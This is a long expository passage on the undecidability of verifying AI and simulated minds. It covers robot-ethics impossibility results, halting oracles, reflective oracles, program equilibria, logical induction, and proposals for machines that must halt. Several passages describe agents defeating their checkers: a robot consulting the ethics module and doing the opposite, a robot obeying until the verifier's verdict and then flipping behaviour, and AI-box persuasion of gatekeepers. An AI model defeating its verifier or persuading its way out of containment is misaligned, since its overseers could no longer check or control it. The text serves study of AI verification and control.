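Fox knows that a syntactic trait can be undecidable too, but his proof of this (Proposition 4) has a gap. For each number n, he considers the trait of having n states and halting on every input. He assumes that each of these traits is decidable, and infers that a single machine H can decide them all, given n as input. He then uses H to solve the halting problem, which is a contradiction.

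The inference to H is invalid because there might be a separate checker for each n but no program that can find the right checker when given n. This happens when all the machines use the same tape symbols. There are then only finitely many machines with n states, apart from differences in labelling, so a finite table of answers decides the trait for each n. No single program can produce all the tables. If machines may use any number of symbols, a finite table is no longer enough, but the step from many checkers to one is still invalid.

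Fox's conclusion is nevertheless true, and we can prove it simply with another trait, which is halting on every input and having an even number of states. This trait is syntactic, because adding an unused state makes an even number odd without changing any output. We can give any machine an even number of states by adding an unused one if necessary, without changing whether it halts. We could then use a checker for the trait to determine whether the original machine halts on every input. No checker can determine this for all machines, so the trait is undecidable.

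Fox also proves a test for undecidability that he hopes might apply to intelligence (Theorem 8). A family here is the set of all machines that give the same outputs for the same inputs. A trait is undecidable if it includes at least one whole family and a finite, nonzero number of machines from families it only partly includes. The theorem is correct, but it can't apply to intelligence if Fox's conjecture is true. Every family contains machines too slow to meet the time limit, so intelligence couldn't include a whole family.

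His other reason for suspecting that containment is undecidable is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky succeeded in three out of five attempts. This is evidence that people are bad at containing a persuasive agent, but it is irrelevant to whether a program could recognise one from its code.

### Robots that always respond in time

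The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann have studied robots that behave more like minds than textbook programs do. These robots run indefinitely, repeatedly sensing their surroundings, planning and acting. Each cycle must finish within a limited time, so a long computation can't freeze the robot.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) show in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, a report from Utrecht University, that no algorithm can correctly determine for every robot whether it will always obey a given rule. This holds even if an observer can read the robot's program and watch the robot for any finite period. For the proof, they take a robot that obeys the rule and add a Turing machine to its program. In each cycle, the robot runs this machine for another 100 steps. If the machine ever halts, the robot switches to behaviour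 that sometimes breaks the rule, so the robot always obeys if and only if the machine never halts. A time limit on each cycle makes no difference, because the robot runs only 100 of the machine's steps per cycle.

This proof requires robots with unlimited memory. The second result covers robots with limited memory and gives the observer more information. When one robot is about to send a message to another, the observer can see both robots' programs, internal states and surroundings. The observer consults a module that must return yes or no on whether the message will obey the rule. The robots can consult the same module.

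A robot can exploit this access to make the module fail. Suppose it is ethical to tell another robot to go left and unethical to tell it to go right. Before sending its message, the first robot asks the module whether the message will be ethical. If the module answers "yes", the robot sends "go right", and if it answers "no", the robot sends "go left", so the module is wrong either way.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no practical module, "algorithmic or otherwise", can always succeed. But their conclusion depends on the robots having access to the module. An observer that kept the module private could run a copy of the robot's planning step, which always finishes, and see which message it produces.

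A later paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proves a version of Rice's theorem for robots. It treats a robot's behaviour as the set of all the endless sequences of situations and responses that the robot could produce. The robots must be able to run any computation a little at a time, or have an outside computer do so. The theorem covers every rule that some robots obey and others don't, if the rule also meets two conditions:

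- If a sequence breaks the rule, it still does so when a finite period of idling comes first.
- If a sequence of endless idling breaks the rule, it still does so when a finite period of activity comes first.

The rule "Never harm anyone" meets both conditions, but "Harm no one in the first thousand cycles" fails the first. A robot that would do harm in cycle 500 could obey the second rule by idling for a thousand cycles first. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the fact that questions with a time limit are decidable.

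The proof constructs a robot whose design depends on whether always idling obeys the rule. If it does, as with "never harm anyone", the robot idles until a Turing machine halts and then behaves like a robot that breaks the rule. If idling breaks the rule, as with "answer every call for help", the robot behaves properly until the machine halts and then idles forever. In both cases, the robot always obeys if and only if the machine never halts.

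Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that both reads a robot's program and tests the robot in situations the verifier chooses. The verifier must eventually stop and answer "yes" or "no", and its answer must not depend on which test it chose. The robot can follow the verifier's progress and see its answer. It obeys the rule until the verifier stops. It then breaks the rule if the answer was "yes" and keeps obeying it if the answer was "no", so the answer is always wrong.

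Someone outside a simulation can usually inspect its inhabitants without their noticing, and the inhabitants can't defy a verdict they never learn. If the verifier is an ordinary program, a simulated robot could carry a copy and work out the verdict for itself, but its designer would have to know which verifier to copy. Keeping the verdict secret doesn't invalidate the proofs based on halting, because the robot in those proofs never consults the verifier.

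Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", devices that prevent a robot from acting unethically while it operates. This conclusion seems too strong, because a governor does not need to predict the robot's entire future if it can recognise a forbidden act just before the robot performs it and make the robot idle instead.

### What no checker can do, and what follows for one mind

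Watching a simulated person can reveal that they have broken a prohibition, but not that they never will. Pérez-Acle shows that for some rules, watching can't even reveal every violation. One such rule, on confidentiality, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If the two reports contain different words in the same place, the program has broken the rule. But if the reports agree so far and one has stopped growing, an observer can't tell whether it is complete or just slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every violation of this rule or every case of compliance.

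An AI that was good at guessing where to look could find more violations, but it could not remove the limit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a system in which one program proposes ways to make a target misbehave and another tests each proposal. If the system must stop after a computable number of attempts, it will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. As with nonperson predicates, if it made only finitely many mistakes, people could correct them by hand, and the corrected system would decide a question that is undecidable.

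Pérez-Acle considers rulebooks that approve a program only when there is machine-checkable evidence that it is safe. If such a rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it must fail to approve some safe program that is only about as long as the rulebook itself. In his example, the forbidden act is opening a safe. The program contains the rulebook and searches for evidence that would make the rulebook approve the program itself. If it finds any, it opens the safe. Since the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

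Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is safe. So a particular checker can fail on a program whose behaviour we fully understand.

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs built to defeat the gatekeeper. He found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and is not typical of random ones. This is weak evidence about minds, because a random program is very unlikely to resemble a mind.

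A particular mind can still be hard to predict. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test, in runs of up to a million steps. A simulated mathematician might decide to do the same search by hand and pull a lever if she found such a number. If she never tired or died, we would have to settle the conjecture to know whether she would ever pull the lever.

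A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that this mathematician never pulls the lever, but there would still be no checker that works for every mind. The lack of a universal checker is therefore not evidence that she is safe, or that she or any other particular mind is unpredictable.

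## Would a more powerful checker settle every case?

No ordinary program can determine, for every simulation, whether anyone in it ever pulls a lever. In 1939, Turing introduced the idea of a more powerful computer, called an oracle machine, which has one extra operation. At any point in a calculation, it can submit a program and an input to an "oracle" and get a correct answer in a single step about whether that program halts on that input. The oracle can't be a program, and nobody knows of a physical process that could do its job. Mathematicians use oracles to compare how hard different questions are.

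### A computer with a halting oracle

With a halting oracle, we could settle the lever question in one query. We would write a program that runs the simulation and stops when someone pulls the lever, then ask the oracle whether that program halts. One query each would also settle whether Antihydra halts and whether the mathematician who tests Goldbach's conjecture by hand will ever pull her lever.

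Suppose the simulated world contains an oracle too. The clerk's room has a booth where the clerk can hand in any ordinary program and input and immediately find out whether the program halts. An oracle machine could run this simulation, because it could supply the booth's answers. But our single query no longer works, because the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs, and the simulation is no longer one.

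No cleverer method works either, because the diagonal argument still applies. If an oracle machine H could always determine whether an oracle machine halts, we could build a machine q that runs H on q itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts. Since q can consult the oracle whenever H does, q is also an oracle machine. H would therefore have to predict q's behavior correctly, but q is built to make that prediction wrong. The clerk can carry out any oracle machine's rules by hand, visiting the booth for each query, and pull the lever if the machine halts. So no oracle machine can decide the lever question for every room with a booth.

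### Why the ladder of oracles has no top

The same proof works for any oracle, whatever questions the oracle answers. A stronger oracle would settle the rooms with booths, but not the rooms whose booths contain the stronger oracle. Call the original halting oracle O₁. We can then define a ladder in which each oracle answers halting questions about machines that use the one below:

| Oracle | Answers halting questions about | Example of what it settles for every ordinary simulation |
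|---|---|---|
| O₁ | ordinary programs | Does anyone ever pull the lever? |
| O₂ | machines that use O₁ | Do people pull it infinitely often? |
| O₃ | machines that use O₂ | Is there a number k such that people pull it exactly k times a day on infinitely many days? |

A machine with O₁ can search for a step after which nobody pulls the lever, but the search never ends if people pull it infinitely often. O₂ can determine whether the search ends.

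We could combine all these oracles into one that receives a number n with each question and gives Oₙ's answer. It would settle every question in the arithmetical hierarchy, however many times the question switches between "there is" and "for every". But the same proof shows that machines using the combined oracle can't solve their own halting problem. An oracle for that problem would begin another sequence of stronger oracles, so no oracle is the most powerful.

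*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that might be producing it, giving more weight to shorter programs. No ordinary program can calculate these predictions exactly. A halting oracle would make that possible, but if the sequence might come from a machine with a halting oracle, the best predictor needs a stronger oracle.

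### Reflective oracles

An oracle on this ladder cannot settle every question about the machines that use it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different type of oracle that avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, and each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes. They couldn't perfectly predict each other by some other method either, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

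A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each query consists of a machine M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is sure to output 0 or 1 eventually, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers "no".
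- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether the agent will pull the lever with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. The agent pulls the lever only after a "no", so if the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, the agent pulls with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "yes". Then r would be 1 and the agent would never pull the lever, a contradiction.
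- If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "no". Then r would be 0 and the agent would always pull the lever, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, with r = 1/2. This is consistent.

So the oracle answers "yes" half the time, and the agent pulls the lever half the time. If the agent asked about a probability of 0.9 instead, it would, by the same reasoning, pull the lever 90% of the time.

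An outside observer can use the oracle to find the first agent's probability as precisely as they like. If they ask whether the probability is greater than 0.49, the answer is always "yes", and for 0.51 it is always "no". But they can't use the oracle to find out whether the agent will pull the lever on a particular occasion.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that consistent answers exist for all machines at once, which is harder to show because machines can query the oracle about one another in endless combinations. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that adding coin flips to an ordinary computer would not be enough, because a reflective oracle changes what machines can compute.

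Even so, a reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine T runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If we ask the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, it must answer "yes" when the program halts. But if the program never halts, T never outputs anything, so the rules don't apply and the oracle may still answer "yes".

### Agents that predict one another

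Reflective oracles were useful to Fallenstein and colleagues because an agent can use one to choose the best action in a world that contains other agents like itself. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. It designs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

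The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". Here the probability is 0.375, so the agent takes action 0 and earns $20. The formula exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the method always finds the better action. It still works when the outcome depends on other agents that use the same method, because the oracle can answer questions about machines that consult it.

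In Matching Pennies, the only consistent result is that both players choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. So in a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

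These agents know the game and each other's programs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) studies agents that must instead learn how the others behave. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict the others if it initially gives their actual strategies some probability, known as a "grain of truth". But the best strategy against a whole class of opponents usually lies outside that class, so if every agent plays its best strategy, each may do something the others never considered.

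One class without this problem comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best strategy against this class always belongs to it. This stops being true if we add "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

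Leike and colleagues showed that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger class with the same property. This class includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute, and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole class.

A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee sensible play when agents must also learn the rules of the game. In one example, the first player in Matching Pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and would do better by always playing tails. But each player starts out almost certain that changing its strategy would forfeit all future rewards, so neither experiments.

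The solution is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

Several recent papers extend these results:

- Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or fully proved a solution to the original grain of truth problem. That problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, concerns players who know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues solved it and extended the theory to agents that are uncertain about their own future choices.
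- Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. When two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, which gives both a reason to cooperate.
- Kusum studied sequences that follow a rule only in part, such as one in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the others are arbitrary. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule. Kusum proved that a version with a reflective oracle always learns it.

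The main weakness of this approach is that all the agents need the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself. If two agents used different oracles in a game with several equilibria, each could play its part in a different equilibrium. Without an oracle, the original problem remains, as it does for the learning agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026).

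### A cheaper way to stop the regress

Agents can sometimes simulate each other without an oracle. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In the version he describes in a podcast interview (AXRP, *49*, 2026), each program either takes $1 for its own player or gives the other player $3.

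Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, but an extra space in one of them would make both defect. Oesterheld's program doesn't need an exact match:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without simulating anything.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do whatever the opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on, but each run stops the chain with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the chance of exactly n nested simulations is 0.9ⁿ × 0.1, so the expected number is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Including the original program, that makes ten runs on average. The chance of at least 50 nested simulations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

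An opponent doesn't gain by defecting either. If it cooperates with probability c, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9c. The opponent's expected payoff is then 3(0.1 + 0.9c) + (1 − c) = 1.3 + 1.7c dollars, which is $3 if it always cooperates but only $1.30 if it always defects. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program of a different design, which cooperates if it can prove its opponent will.

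This method doesn't get around the halting problem. If the opponent runs forever, a program that simulates it will run forever too. The method can also fail with three players, because a program that simulates both of the others starts two new chains. With ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average. The chance s that the whole process ends satisfies s = 0.1 + 0.9s², and the relevant solution is s = 1/9, so the programs would run forever eight times out of nine.

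Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, but removes one or more numbers from the start of the list it gives them. Their counts are therefore lower, so every chain of simulations must end.

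The simulations can still take a lot of computation. With three players and a count of nine, the rules lead to 4⁹ = 262,144 runs if the programs never reuse a result.

### Answers that are right eventually

A checker can also do more if it is allowed to change its answer. For example, it could display "no" as soon as it receives a simulation, run the simulation, and switch to "yes" if someone pulls the lever. It would change its answer at most once, and its final answer would always be right. But as long as it displayed "no", we wouldn't know whether that answer was final, and no program can compute, for every simulation, a time after which the answer won't change.

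Mathematicians call a quantity limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the correct value, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. For yes-or-no questions, a checker that may revise its answer finitely many times is exactly as powerful as a machine with a halting oracle:

- An oracle machine can replace the checker by asking, after each step, whether the checker will ever change its answer again. When the oracle answers "no", the current answer is final.
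- A checker can imitate an oracle machine by the clerk's earlier method of provisionally answering "no" to each halting question and correcting any mistakes later.

Letting a checker revise its answer isn't enough to settle whether people in a simulation pull a lever infinitely often. The checker might switch to "yes" after every pull and back to "no" after a long wait, but it could keep switching forever.

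Leike and colleagues proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their program builds a table of the oracle's answer probabilities. At stage k, the table has approximate entries for the first k queries, and the program runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check for conflicts. If it can't extend the table without a conflict, it goes back and changes earlier entries. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so every part of the table eventually settles, but we can't tell when.

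This also shows that reflective oracles don't in general solve the halting problem. If a machine could use this one to decide halting, it could compute anything limit computable, including the oracle's answer probabilities. The machine could then compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior without querying the oracle, and always do the opposite, so the oracle could not give a consistent answer about it.

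### Betting on whether a program halts

A provisional "no" would be more useful if it came with a probability. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory for reasoners that don't know all of these consequences.

Logical induction treats a mathematical claim like a stock whose price, between $0 and $1, serves as the claim's probability. Each day, a separate program adds newly proved theorems to a list. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a logical inductor by the condition that no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

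Some claims can't be proved or refuted, so shares in them may never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the theory values a trader's shares by considering every combination of true and false claims that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, if a theorem shows that two claims can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.

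Suppose that a simple rule generates an endless list of programs, all of which halt, though some take an extremely long time. If the market kept pricing "program n halts" at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share in every program and earn 40 cents each time one halted. The profits would be unlimited, so the prices must rise towards $1. *Logical Induction* proves three results about lists of this kind:

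- If every program on the list halts, the probability given on day n to "program n halts" approaches 1 as n grows.
- If the axioms prove of each program that it never halts, this probability approaches 0.
- If none of the programs ever halts, whether or not anyone can prove it, the probability given to "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, where f can be any deadline that a program can compute.

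A much simpler reasoner could give every claim a probability of 0 until a proof appeared and then switch to 1. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes, this reasoner would eventually be right about every provable claim. But until someone proved that a slow program halts, it would give that claim a probability of 0. A logical inductor can learn the pattern before the proofs arrive.

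The guarantees are weaker for a program that never halts if the axioms can't prove that it never halts. If ZFC is consistent, one example is the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. A logical inductor based on ZFC learns not to expect this machine to halt by any computable deadline, but the probability it assigns to the machine ever halting approaches a number above 0. *Logical Induction* puts such machines in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after a very long time.

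The paper also considers the objection that the halting problem is really about self-reference. Suppose that program n looks up the market's price on day n for the claim "program n pulls the lever", and pulls it only if the price is below 50 cents. If the prices stayed well below 50 cents, every claim would be true and traders could make unlimited profits by buying. If they stayed well above, every claim would be false and traders could do the same by selling. The prices therefore approach 50 cents. Each program still either pulls the lever or doesn't, depending on which side of 50 cents the price falls, but the theory requires traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so they can't exploit these tiny differences.

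All these guarantees concern the long run. They don't give a date by which the price for any particular simulation will be reliable, so today's estimate of whether one simulated person will ever pull a lever could be badly wrong.

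## Which restrictions on a simulation guarantee an answer, and what do they cost?

Nobody knows how to build a halting oracle, and no oracle would settle every question. We can instead keep an ordinary checker and limit the simulations it has to handle. The proof that no checker can predict whether the clerk will pull the lever, which he does if a Turing machine halts, requires him to have endless paper and time. We can limit a simulation's memory, its running time, the inputs it can receive or the language it is written in.

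### Finite memory

Suppose a simulation has M bits of memory and is closed, meaning that nothing from outside affects it once it starts. It has 2^M possible states, but steps 0 through 2^M make 2^M + 1 steps, so at least one state must occur twice. Each state determines the next, so the simulation then repeats the same loop forever.

For example, three bits can store a number from 0 to 7. Suppose each step squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, the simulation runs 0, 1, 2, 5 and then alternates between 2 and 5 forever, so it never reaches 7 and returns to 5 infinitely often.

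The states before the loop and those in it describe the simulation's whole infinite history. A checker can therefore answer every question in the arithmetical hierarchy about levers, including those that a halting oracle can't decide. To find out whether people pull a lever infinitely often, the checker runs the simulation for 2^M steps, by which time the loop must have begun, and then for another 2^M steps, which cover the loop at least once. People pull the lever infinitely often if and only if someone pulls it during the second 2^M steps.

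The checker doesn't need much memory for this. It needs M bits for the simulation and about M more for a counter. The real cost is time:

| Memory | Number of states | Time to run through them at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | about 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 266 bits | about 10⁸⁰ | about 4 × 10⁶³ years |
| 10¹⁵ bits | a number with about 301 trillion digits | a number of years with about 301 trillion digits |

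A short line of text takes about 266 bits, and 10⁸⁰ is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The last row uses a rough figure for the information in a human brain's synapses, from the discussion of *Dreams of AIXI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong around 2010. The estimate is weak evidence, but even if it were a million times too high, the number of states would still have about 301 million digits.

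A cleverer checker might avoid running through all the states, but there is good reason to doubt that this is always possible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², in the length n of the problem's description. A short program with M bits of memory has a compact description, even though it has 2^M states. Whether such a simulation ever reaches a given state is a PSPACE problem, because the counter method needs only about 2M bits.

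It is also as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. A program that solves a problem with a modest amount of memory is itself a compactly described simulation, and the answer to the problem is "yes" if the simulation reaches the state in which it outputs "yes". A checker that could answer all such questions in polynomial time would therefore solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists expect to be impossible.

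*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses a related result to argue that checking an AI in even one fixed, finite environment can be hopeless in practice. The paper infers that some of these checks take exponential time if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE. This doesn't follow, because some running times, such as 2^√n, grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The result also concerns the worst case, so a particular simulation, such as a clock with a billion bits of memory, may still be very easy to predict.

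A simulation with finite memory that receives inputs from outside need not fall into a loop, but a checker can still find out whether any sequence of inputs would lead to someone pulling the lever. The checker lists the states that the simulation could be in after one step, then adds those it could be in after two, and so on until a round adds nothing new. This takes at most 2^M rounds.

The guarantee holds only if M includes all the memory the simulation can use. With finite memory and an endless supply of paper, the clerk can carry out any computation. A simulated mind with a fixed number of neurons and an unlimited notebook can do the same, so the lever question is undecidable again.

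The same applies to a language model with unlimited external storage. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a model that works through a Turing machine's run, writing a harmless sentence about each step and a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts. Real computers have finite storage, so the question is decidable in principle for any real system, but each added bit of storage doubles the number of states.

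### Time limits and the cost of prediction

A time limit guarantees an answer even if the simulation's memory is unlimited, since a checker can run the simulation up to the deadline. But the answer doesn't cover anything after that. The run may also take a lot of computation, and if the simulation contains a person, running it creates that person. A much faster way to predict the outcome would help with the last two problems.

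The discussion of *Dreams of AIXI* included a long dispute about whether this is possible. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every program that might explain its observations. The essay argues that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will run detailed simulations of worlds like ours, because simulation is the core of intelligence. Its author added that, in general, the only way to know fully what a program will do is to simulate all of it, which amounts to copying it.

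A user called rhollerith replied that hardly anyone needs to know everything a program will do. The owner of a chess program wants to know that it will make legal moves and win often, and a bank wants to know that its software won't lose track of money. A programmer can prove properties like these without running the program. As an example, rhollerith posted a short program for adding a list of numbers, said they had never run it, and offered $10 for any input that would make it fail.

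Another user, wnoise, suggested a circular list, whose end leads back to its beginning, so the program would keep adding forever. rhollerith conceded the point but noted that the program would still work on every other list and that wnoise had found the flaw without running it either.

The time hierarchy theorem supports part of what the essay's author said. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965. Suppose f(n) is a number of steps that a machine can count off when it receives an input of length n. Then there is a yes-or-no problem with two properties:

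- Some Turing machine solves it in at most a constant times f(n) log f(n) steps.
- No Turing machine solves it in a number of steps that grows strictly more slowly than f(n).

If f(n) is n², for example, some problem is solvable in about n² log n steps but not in n^1.9 steps. The proof uses the problem of predicting whether a given machine will output "yes" within f(n) steps. As with the halting problem under a time limit, a diagonal argument rules out any method much faster than running the machine. The extra factor of log f(n) accounts for the additional steps needed to imitate the machine and keep count of its steps.

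So there are particular programs whose outputs nobody can compute much faster on all inputs. But the theorem doesn't show that a human mind is one of those programs. The theorem also allows speed-ups by a constant factor. For example, a Turing machine can run a thousand times faster if its designer combines many tape symbols into one and many steps into one. The theorem also concerns inputs of every length, so it doesn't apply to a single question about what one mind will do tonight.

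rhollerith was therefore right that the theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs. The essay's author also acknowledged that shortcuts exist, pointing out that an exact emulation of a desktop computer doesn't need to include its molecules. If minds have a similar separation between levels, predicting a person could be far cheaper than simulating all the physics in their brain. It might still require a copy of the person's thinking.

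According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), the physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that most non-trivial systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no other method reaches their results in substantially fewer steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines irreducibility formally and proves that no method of computing the nth state of an irreducible system can be faster than the simulation itself. To apply this result to a mind, someone would first have to prove that the mind met the definition.

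It can also be misleading to talk about the fastest way to compute something. *Empirical Encounters* describes Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For every algorithm that solves such a problem, there is another that is significantly faster.

Irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability, as the philosophy paper *Setting the Demons Loose* argues. For example, we could take an irreducible simulation and add a lever that nothing in the program can move. Working out the full state at step n would still take about n steps, but we would know immediately that the lever never moves.

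### Machines that must stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed that AI systems should have a built-in guarantee that they will stop, first in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and then at greater length in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no checker can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They suggest building AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of checking a finished system of unknown design.

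Their definition of alignment uses a "judge", a program J(i, o) that takes an input i and the AI's output o and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if the judge returns "true" for every input. A basic neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each one and then run the judge on the output.

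This makes alignment decidable, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is impractical. A 1,000-character message takes up about 8,000 bits, so there are roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs. The researchers mention that a checker could instead examine groups of inputs on which the network behaves in the same simple way.

Their more practical suggestion is an output filter:

1. Run the AI on the input i to get an output o.
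2. Run the judge on i and o.
3. If the judge accepts o, release it. Otherwise, release a substitute that the judge is known to accept for this input.

The filtered system is aligned by construction, so no one has to check every input. Running the judge takes extra time, and the system is less useful whenever it gives the substitute. The filter would guarantee bad outputs if the judge were bad, and Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the hardest part.

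The filter also prevents bad outputs if the AI runs forever, because it then never releases anything. Whether the AI stops matters only if producing no output is also a failure, as it would be for a system that controls a car. A more serious weakness is that the judge examines one output at a time, so it could approve each step of a harmful plan if no single step looked harmful.

Melo and colleagues recognise that the guarantee can disappear when a system runs in a loop. A language model produces text one piece at a time and normally finishes when it produces a special end marker. Nothing ensures that it will produce one, so developers stop it after a fixed number of pieces. But an AI agent may call the model repeatedly, using each answer to choose its next step. The agent can then run forever even though every call to the model stops. Developers of some reasoning models make this worse by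 adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise finish, to extend its reasoning.

The proposed solution is a counter for the whole system, or a hidden parameter that changes as the system runs and eventually forces it into a final state. The system can have several final states, as long as it can't leave them and there are few enough for experts to examine, perhaps about 2⁵, or 32. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable time. That is generous, since a computer performing a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach it.

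They also suggest giving the AI a reason to stop. If R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t, the AI's goal would be to maximise

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

The penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward, so the AI would do better to stop. Melo and colleagues compare an AI without such a penalty to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. They describe the penalty as a mathematical guarantee of stopping, but it is one only if the AI pursues the goal its designers specified, and their paper is mostly about the danger that it will pursue a different one. A counter that cuts the system off is safer because it works whatever goal the AI pursues.

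### Why always stopping is not enough

Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is guaranteed to stop, its other non-trivial properties become decidable too. This is true only if the system has finitely many possible inputs, because a checker can then try them all.

To see why, take any Turing machine M and define a function f on the whole numbers:

f(n) = 1 if M stops at exactly step n, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

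For a program M, let f(n) be 1 if M stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f(n) by running M for at most n steps, so it always stops. Its output is 0 for every n if and only if M never stops. A checker that could determine whether programs like this always output 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, even though every program it checked was certain to stop.

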